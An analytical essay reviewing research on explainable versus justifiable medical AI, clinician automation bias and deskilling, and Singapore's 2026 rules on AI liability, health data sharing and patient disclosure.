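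Better reasoning from an AI might make things worse. Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor who hires a famous rhetorician to justify all her decisions. He can argue convincingly for almost anything, including claims we know to be false, so his speeches give her patients no reason to trust her. The same would be true of a language model used to defend every recommendation.

They add that a good argument for one decision may not help predict the next. Hal's love of food may be an excellent reason for him to choose palliative care, but nobody has tested whether a love of food predicts which patients do better with it. Developers have tested the black box's own method on many patients, and a faithful explanation would show doctors a method with a record of success.

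The paper's remarks on GPT-4 are out of date, since current models reason far better. Even GPT-4 was stronger at medicine than the paper suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4, working alone, scored a median of 92 percent on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74 percent for doctors using conventional resources.

The rest of the argument is stronger. More capable models do not make patients or doctors better at judging arguments, and a more skilled rhetorician is harder to catch. But the rhetorician is untrustworthy because his job is to defend whatever the doctor decides. Developers could instead let the second system report when it finds no good case for a recommendation, and Lim and colleagues accept that such a system could be very valuable.

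The point about prediction is only partly right. As the paper notes, developers could test a strong second system's reasoning on new patients and, if it did well, drop the first system. The hospital would then have one model that both makes recommendations and gives reasons for them. The question of transparency would return, because the hospital would still need to know whether those reasons actually produced the recommendations. The paper's own proposal, that a language model could put explanations of a black box into everyday language, has a similar weakness, since that model might also give a plausible but inaccurate account. Researchers can at least check that account against the black box's behaviour.

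### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Lim and colleagues argue that black boxes encourage automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, because a doctor who knows only that a system is accurate may defer to it. Black boxes can also lead users to abandon a good tool after an error they cannot explain. Transparent models should help users judge when to rely on them, and the paper cites two studies from 2023 in which explanations reduced over-reliance, though the effect varied with the type of explanation and the field.

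The bias can be large. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to the bias but doesn't measure how often it affects them in hospitals.

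Jabbour and colleagues tested the remedy in a randomised experiment, published in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They first worked without AI and got 73.0 percent right. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from a deliberately biased one, and half of them also saw explanations based on the chest X-rays. The table gives the change in accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

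| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, and even that difference could be chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful benefit remains possible. More worryingly, the explanations openly showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Lim and colleagues expect a doctor to spot the mistake in a situation very much like this one.

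Lim and colleagues discuss this experiment and blame the design of the explanations and the clinicians' limited knowledge of AI. They recommend plain language and basic training. They could also fairly argue that highlighted X-rays may not be faithful enough to count as transparent under their definition, but that would mean the paper's main practical claim still lacks a direct test.

Evidence on training is not encouraging. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice from a language model with errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The course did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, but because the trial had no untrained group, it is unknown whether the course helped.

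Better explanations may help more, though recent evidence is limited. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the model raised it to 88.5 percent, but this gain was not statistically significant. In another experiment the review covers, with 118 people, counterfactual explanations beat two common alternatives on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These explanations show how an image would have to differ for the model to give a different answer. The participants were not clinicians, however, and greater trust is useful only if the model is reliable.

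### Whether working with AI erodes skill

Lim and colleagues also hope that critical engagement will prevent deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop using. The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI system that flags possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the system with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

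Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised and suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the doctors' workload had also grown, with the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubling to 1,382. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Healthcare in Europe (2025) gives a detection rate of 25.3 percent for procedures done with AI, also below the original 28.4 percent. Since AI usually raises detection in trials, this suggests something else, such as fatigue or a different mix of patients, lowered detection both with and without AI.

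A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among endoscopists who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

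| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found neither group clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, which would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. However, some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did few procedures in the last phase, and nearly two years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

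Neither study tested whether transparency protects clinicians' skills, because neither compared a system that gives reasons with one that doesn't. Deskilling is a plausible worry, but the evidence for it is mixed, and the idea that explanations would prevent it remains a hypothesis.

### Accuracy against transparency

Lim and colleagues leave hospitals to weigh transparency against accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model picks the better treatment for 95 of 100 patients and a doctor for 85. If the doctor always defers to the model, 95 patients get the better treatment. If seeing the model's reasons helps her correct two of its errors, but she also rejects four good recommendations because the reasons look odd, the total falls to 93. Engaging with the reasons helps these patients only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, though what she learns may still help later patients.

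The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be lethal too. A model helps patients only if clinicians use it well, and experts often reject algorithms they find opaque, even ones that outperform them. Developers therefore have a reason to build models that clinicians can understand, whether or not the clinicians' preference is rational. Hatherley and colleagues go further than Lim and colleagues in arguing that a less accurate model can sometimes produce better health. They also have less faith in explanations added to a black box afterwards, which they regard as incomplete approximations that add a new source of uncertainty.

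They note that the trade-off may not always exist. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can match black boxes when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure, as medical data often do. Where she is right, a hospital has little reason to choose the black box.

Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy alone does not guarantee a benefit. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, hardly better than those without it and far below the model alone. But these doctors could ask the model for arguments in plain English, and being able to do so made little difference. A critic could equally conclude that they should have deferred to the model more.

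In other settings, clinicians do well with very little explanation. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can easily check its output, for example by looking again at a marked spot. Checking a fluently written diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. If that is right, transparency matters most for treatment recommendations like Alice's, which nobody can verify by looking at a scan. The trials so far provide little evidence about such recommendations.

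### Disagreements and emergencies

Pozzi and colleagues think it is too simple to say that the doctor in the second case must either defer to the AI or defy it. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The doctor could repeat a test, look for more evidence, or settle on a shorter course of the drug. Pozzi and colleagues therefore oppose any fixed rule for such cases, whether to defer, to overrule the AI, or to call in a colleague. A disagreement may show that the evidence is uncertain, or that the doctor and the AI are weighing different risks.

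This makes the dilemma less severe, since even an unexplained disagreement can prompt a doctor to reconsider. But the reasons are still useful, because a compromise between two treatments is not automatically safer than either, and the doctor can judge it better if she knows whether the system considered the history of bleeding.

Critical engagement takes time, so Lim and colleagues accept that it may be worth less in emergencies. They cite a study of cardiac arrest in children, in which each additional minute before the ambulance arrived reduced the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12 percent. Some emergency clinicians still want to know why a system suggests a diagnosis, so that they can decide whether to order more tests, and an interpretable score may be quick enough to read. But the nurse in the paper's example is dealing with a suspected cardiac arrest, and should start treatment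 at once and study the breathing pattern afterwards.

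## Accountability, data protection and trust in Singapore's rules, 2026

How a doctor handles an AI's advice depends partly on what regulators ask of her, the hospital that bought the system and the company that built it. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng et al., 2026), Schaefer and four colleagues examined Singapore's rules and found that the country has generally kept pace with other leaders in AI. They also found that its documents fit together poorly and give too little guidance on several hard questions, such as who is liable when an AI makes a mistake.

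### Nine documents and nine risks

The team searched the websites of the health ministry, the device regulator and the professional councils, and chose nine public documents. Four deal with AI and medical software. The other five are codes of conduct for doctors, dentists, pharmacists, allied health professionals, and nurses and midwives.

The Health Sciences Authority (HSA) registers medical devices and introduced guidelines for AI devices in 2019 (Rahayu Mahzam, *Closing Address by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at AI in Health Symposium 2025*, 2025). In 2021 the HSA, the Ministry of Health and the public health system's IT agency published the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines (AIHGle). The OECD's database of AI policies describes AIHGle as recommendations, mainly for AI medical devices, that also point developers to the HSA's registration requirements. *Attitudes Towards the Use of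 Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists AIHGle's principles as fairness, responsibility, transparency and explainability, and patient-centricity. A company must therefore register its device, but AIHGle's guidance on making the device fair is only advisory.

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues checked the documents against nine risks from *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, the 2024 review by Savulescu and three others:

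- tools that nobody has evaluated in the setting where clinicians use them
- bias and discrimination
- breaches of privacy and confidentiality
- machine paternalism
- neglect of the differences between patients' values
- unclear responsibility for harm
- loss of trust
- decisions without an explanation or justification
- deskilling and the dehumanisation of care

For each document, they recorded whether it addressed a risk fully, partly or not at all. They compared the documents with one another, and then with frameworks from the United States, Britain, the European Union, Australia, China, Brazil and Japan. None of the five professional codes explicitly mentions the ethical use of AI, so although AIHGle contains advice for hospitals, a doctor will find nothing explicit on the subject in the code that binds her.

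The choice of risk list affects the result. Savulescu also co-wrote the 2024 paper about Alice, and the review's entry on explanation already holds that justification serves patients better. When Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues recommend justifiability, they are partly repeating a view already in their list of risks.

They also left out Singapore's rules on generative AI, saying the subject was too large. This is a serious omission in 2026, and an awkward one for this group, since the second system in Justifiable AI would probably be a language model. They acknowledge that they move quickly from concepts to policy, and describe their fourteen recommendations as prompts for thought rather than strong prescriptions. They do not sort the recommendations by type of tool, although a model that keeps learning after release needs different supervision from one that stays fixed.

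In August 2026, Tan Kiat How told a health technology conference that the ministry had recently updated its guidelines to AIHGle 2.0, which sets out responsibilities across an AI system's life cycle (Tan, 2026, *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State*). The May paper does not specify which version it covers, so some of its criticisms of AIHGle may apply only to the older text.

### Justifiability as a standard for regulators

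Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues propose that regulators may judge a tool by its justifiability if nobody can explain how it works. They point out that doctors already use drugs they do not fully understand, such as aspirin. The 2022 paper made the same point using lithium.

In the 2024 paper, a decision was justifiable to a patient if it fitted her values and she could see that it did. In the 2026 paper, justifiability is meant to ensure that using a tool leads to good outcomes. Professionals must be able to justify relying on the tool, and the resulting decisions must match patients' values. Unlike the 2024 definition, this one includes good outcomes and does not say that the patient must see that the decision fits her values. Bob's studies of his algorithm would do much to meet this standard, although in the 2024 paper they did not answer Alice's question.

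The wider meaning is easier for a regulator to use. The HSA can examine evidence of outcomes before a product goes on sale, but nobody can know whether a recommendation fits Alice until her consultation. However, a product could then pass review because of its average results and still give patients like Alice nothing to discuss. A guideline that adopts the term would need to state the two requirements separately.

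The paper calls both explainability and justifiability contested, and says that any substitution of one for the other needs scrutiny. Explanations also help people audit a system, challenge its decisions, trace its errors and hold someone legally accountable, while the argument for justifiability concerns only trust and the patient's experience. The paper's conclusion omits this caution and recommends "emphasizing justifiability over explainability". The caution is important because guidelines have to serve investigators as well as patients. If a system misses a tumour, a plausible reason that the system never used will not help investigators find out why.

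### Who answers for a mistake

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues want clearer rules on how clinicians, institutions and developers share liability. They start from a 2021 analysis of Singapore's negligence law by the legal scholar G. K. Y. Chan. In diagnosis and treatment, a doctor is generally not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that opinion is logically defensible. A court considers only what was known at the time. A developer may be negligent if it anticipates harm from an algorithm but fails to take reasonable steps to prevent it by modifying the algorithm. It may escape liability if the system learned in ways so unpredictable that nobody could have foreseen the risk. Its liability also depends on whether it knew, or should have known, how people would use the system.

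Suppose the lung-cancer model from the earlier example misses a tumour in clinical use, and the radiologist accepts its result. She has a good defence if responsible radiologists rely on such models in the same way, but there may be no settled practice while the technology is new. The developer has a good defence if the error came from a pattern that nobody anticipated. The hospital may be at fault if it bought the model without testing it on its own patients. If it did test the model, all three may have acted reasonably, and the patient may have nobody to sue.

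Chan's account also implies that a developer whose system learns unpredictably may be better protected than one whose system fails in known ways, which is an uncomfortable incentive. A court could reply that anyone who sells a system that keeps changing should expect some changes to be harmful. Chan expects courts to have trouble setting any standard of care for medical AI, because the technology is a "moving target". Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues therefore ask regulators to say how developers should validate their systems and how far clinicians may rely on them. They reject a single formula and would vary liability with the degree of human oversight, the roles of those involved and the risk of the tool. That is sensible, but they do not say how liability should be divided in any particular case.

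They also warn against requiring doctors to document their reasons whenever they override an AI. Such a rule would be meant to control over-reliance on AI but could encourage it, because only doctors who reject the AI's advice would have the extra work of writing a note, which a lawyer might later use against them.

AIHGle 2.0 may help by stating who should do what, and a court could consult it when deciding what was reasonable. But guidelines do not themselves determine who must compensate an injured patient.

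The paper's advice about trust follows from the same concern with accountability. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues hold that trust properly applies to moral agents, so "trust in AI" is best understood as a metaphor. Patients should be able to trust the people who build and use a tool, and the tool should be reliable, meaning that its outputs are valid and useful. The researchers want developers and hospitals to warn users against treating software as a person when doing so could harm those users. They accept that institutions also matter to trust.

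The distinction is useful because a hospital can measure reliability. It can report, for example, that a model found 90 of 100 tumours in a test, and patients can hold the hospital to account for running the test properly. Campaigning against the use of the word "trust" for technology would achieve less, because Singaporeans evidently use it for both technology and physicians. In the survey by Toh and colleagues, 88 percent of respondents said they had some or a lot of trust in technology, compared with 95 percent for physicians.

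### When software may work alone

The usual safeguard is human review, but it takes time and does not always improve the result. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues credit AIHGle for recommending that hospitals establish a tool's baseline performance, but say it lacks guidance on when full automation is appropriate. They would allow more automation only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

In an invented example, software working alone misses 12 of every 1,000 fractures, while software and a radiologist together miss 10. The radiologist catches two more fractures but has to look at every scan, including the many that show no fracture. To decide whether this is worthwhile, a hospital needs to know how serious the missed fractures are and what else the radiologist could do with the time, as well as the accuracy figures.

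Reviewing cases may also keep clinicians in practice. The National University Health System, one of Singapore's public hospital groups, has introduced "AI-free periods" in which staff work without AI to maintain their skills. Ngiam Kee Yuan, who heads its AI office, says it is not clear that AI will inevitably cause deskilling, which fits the mixed evidence from colonoscopy. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues would prefer to decide for each skill whether to automate the task fully or protect human practice. This is better than a blanket rule if someone can identify the skills clinicians will need when the software fails, but the paper does not identify them.

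Elsewhere the paper cites a proposed European charter that would give patients a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact. The paper does not reconcile these rights with its openness to full automation. If patients have them, a favourable balance of benefits and risks would not be enough to justify removing the doctor.

Officials are now considering AI systems that do more than make recommendations. In the August speech, Tan said that a professional can review an AI's draft note before anything happens, but that the risks change once a system can act. Tan asked what authority such an agent should have, which decisions humans must still make, and whether staff could reconstruct what happened and stop the system quickly. These systems make the May paper's question about oversight more urgent, because a doctor who reviews an action afterwards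 may be too late to prevent harm.

### Health records that AI can re-identify

Schaefer's earlier work on consent waivers treated de-identification as an important protection. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue that AI weakens it, because software can sometimes identify people from records without names, or infer their race from an X-ray.

A hospital can reduce the risk that patients will be identified by making its records harder to match to individuals. But rules on identification alone would not prevent a company from treating everyone in an inferred group worse, because it could do so without learning any patient's name.

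According to the paper, official guidelines say that the data protection provisions of Singapore's general privacy law, the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), do not apply to a third party that receives only de-identified data. The guidelines acknowledge that such data could be re-identified, but only advise the organisation sharing it to use "contractual safeguards". A contract binds only those who sign it, so it does little about a hacker or a later recipient. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues suggest mandatory technical safeguards for shared medical data, though they do not specify them, as well as a wider scope for the Act's provisions and strict statutory limits on using AI for surveillance. The PDPA was not among their nine documents, so this recommendation rests on a narrower reading of the law than their others.

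The Health Information Bill, which Parliament debated in January 2026, covers part of the gap. The ministry plans to bring it into force from early 2027. Tan (2026) explained in *Opening Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State* that the bill requires all licensed healthcare providers to contribute to the National Electronic Health Record. They will have to submit diagnoses, medications, laboratory results, radiological images and other key information. The ministry may share identifiable records for public health purposes, such as tracing patients who received a contaminated drug, and anonymised records for broader purposes in the public interest.

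In *Closing Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State*, Tan (2026) confirmed to members of parliament that research on de-identified records could include training AI models. Such research would go through established platforms such as TRUST. The ministry would be "extremely cautious" about requests from companies and would share only the data necessary for the purpose. Recipients would have to protect the data against loss and misuse. A first offence of unauthorised access to the national record carries a fine of up to S$50,000, two years in prison, or both.

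In her 2025 speech praising TRUST, Rahayu Mahzam described research with "controlled access and vetted outputs". These controls come closer than a contract to what Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues want, because staff can check what leaves the system. But they protect only the data that researchers use through that platform. The paper's criticism of the PDPA still applies when a hospital sends its own de-identified scans directly to a company.

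The bill also gives patients little control over secondary use of their data. They may restrict which healthcare providers see their national record, but providers must still contribute to it. In *Speech by Louis Chua on the Health Information Bill*, the opposition member asked the government to consider giving patients more control over secondary uses, as Taiwan and the European Union do for identifiable data. Tan rejected a proposal to extend the restrictions to broader uses such as policy planning, saying incomplete records would make the analysis less useful. The same argument is often made for waiving consent, but here it applies to a database that will eventually cover nearly everyone in the country.

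### What patients want and what say they have

AIHGle calls for "patient-centric" design and for developers to involve all stakeholders, but Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues say it does not specify who represents patients or how. They want guidelines to specify whom developers should consult, when, and how much power those people should have. Volunteers from advocacy groups are often confident with technology and well connected to the health system, so developers should also recruit people who differ in age, language, health literacy, disability and severity of illness.

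Most consultation happens after a tool is in use, when its aims are hard to change. Patients consulted during the design of Bob's algorithm might have objected that maximising QALYs ignores events such as the birth of a grandchild. The guidelines should say whether patients can only advise or can also trigger a review or delay a purchase. The paper does not choose between these options, although the value of consultation would depend on the choice.

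Developers also cannot justify a tool to patients, according to the paper, if patients had no part in setting the criteria for justification. This makes a good case for consultation but departs from the 2024 argument. There, the criteria were the individual patient's own values, so no panel could have spoken for Alice.

Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues say that too little is known about what patients want from AI. Toh and colleagues had published some evidence from a survey in Singapore six months earlier. Schaefer was not an author, though the survey used an online panel hosted at his centre. Between August and October 2023, the team invited 1,273 randomly selected panel members, and 596 (47 percent) took part. Respondents imagined going into hospital and repeatedly chose one of three AI systems to support their diagnosis or treatment. The systems differed in six ways. The last three figures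 below are approximate, based on the paper's results for subgroups.

| Feature | Options | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The doctor, or the AI system | 31.5% |
| Explainability | Like a doctor's advice, less well than that, or not at all | 27.7% |
| Discrimination | Tested for it, or not tested | 15.9% |
| Severity | Minor illness only, or severe illness too | About 11% |
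| Quality | Much better than a doctor, somewhat better, or as good | About 9% |
| Decision | Diagnosis, or treatment | About 5% |

Of all the options, respondents most valued an AI whose suggestions someone could explain as well as a doctor's. They also wanted the doctor to remain responsible and the system to have been tested for discrimination. An earlier Danish survey with the same design produced a similar ranking. In Singapore, 87 percent had some or a lot of fear that AI would increase data collection and mass surveillance, so the concern about shared records has some public support.

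The results do not show that patients would accept worse care in return for an explanation. Even the least accurate AI option was as good as a doctor, which probably lowered the score for quality. In an American study that Toh and colleagues cite, people put accuracy ahead of interpretability when they had to choose. But in a study of more than 13,800 hospital patients in 43 countries, about 70 percent preferred explainable AI even if it was somewhat less accurate. How researchers asked the question may explain part of the difference.

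The responsibility score is also hard to apply to the law. Respondents could assign responsibility to the doctor or the AI system, and software cannot pay damages. They could not choose the hospital or the developer, so the survey does not show how they would divide liability among the three parties discussed in the 2026 paper.

The result also doesn't show whether explainability or justifiability is the better standard. Doctors explain their advice by giving medical reasons and relating them to the patient. A second AI that did the same might satisfy many respondents, even if its reasons played no part in the first AI's recommendation. Toh and colleagues take the result as support for explainability and suggest that AIHGle set stricter standards for riskier uses. But their respondents may have wanted reasons they could understand, which both standards aim to provide.

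The sample is another limitation. Panel members were probably more interested in health and ethics than most people, and more than half had a university degree. Only 17 respondents were Malay. The team had to count each of them nearly five times to match the population, so the similar views it found across ethnic groups are weak evidence of agreement.

### Telling patients about the AI

Doctors and patients also need to know which tools are in use. Singapore publishes a register of medical devices but no dedicated public list of approved AI devices like the one in the United States. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues recommend publishing one, and note that a list already appears to exist behind a login that requires a business affiliation. Opening it to the public would take little work, and would let doctors confirm that their hospital's software had passed the checks made before registration.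 Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues overstate the benefit when they say that a list ensures that devices are safe, since safety depends on those checks.

They do not decide whether doctors must tell patients about their use of AI. One of the papers they cite, Hatherley's *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), argues that doctors have no such duty and rejects four arguments for it.

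One argument for telling patients about AI is that it carries risks such as bias and poor performance in new hospitals. Hatherley replies that hospitals should fix or withdraw unsafe systems instead of asking patients to accept them, and that nobody requires doctors to disclose their own biases. Another argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI because of reasonable fears about where it may lead society. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who also worked on the Singapore survey, proposed this right. Hatherley thinks it is far too broad, because patients could then refuse any healthcare practice that raised such fears, and hospitals might have to maintain a second set of equipment without AI.

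The third argument is that doctors must disclose AI use because it would change some patients' decisions. Hatherley answers that doctors do not list every article or half-remembered lecture behind their advice, and that patients' preferences do not determine what doctors must disclose. For example, many patients in a homophobic society might want to know whether their doctor was gay. The last argument is that AI threatens autonomy through hidden values or reasoning that nobody can explain. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who admits to using a black box still cannot explain its output.

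Hatherley also fears that disclosure could protect a hospital that used a poor system, because the hospital might claim that it had done its duty by telling the patient. This is the best point in the paper, and it fits the worries about liability in Singapore. A hospital should not be able to shift the risk to patients by having them sign a form that mentions AI.

The comparison with prejudice is less convincing. It shows that some preferences do not entitle patients to information, but a patient who asks whether anyone has tested a system on people like her is asking about the quality of her care. Bob's case is also difficult for Hatherley, because Bob's only reason for recommending palliative care is the algorithm's record. If he does not mention the algorithm, Alice will assume the judgment is his. Hatherley could say that Bob relies too heavily on the system, but then Bob would have to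 ignore advice that may be better than his own. A narrower duty would avoid this problem by requiring doctors to disclose an AI's role when they cannot give their own reasons for its recommendation.

Hatherley limits the argument to systems that support a clinician's decision and stop learning once released. The argument does not cover the agents Tan described in August, which could act before a doctor had decided anything.
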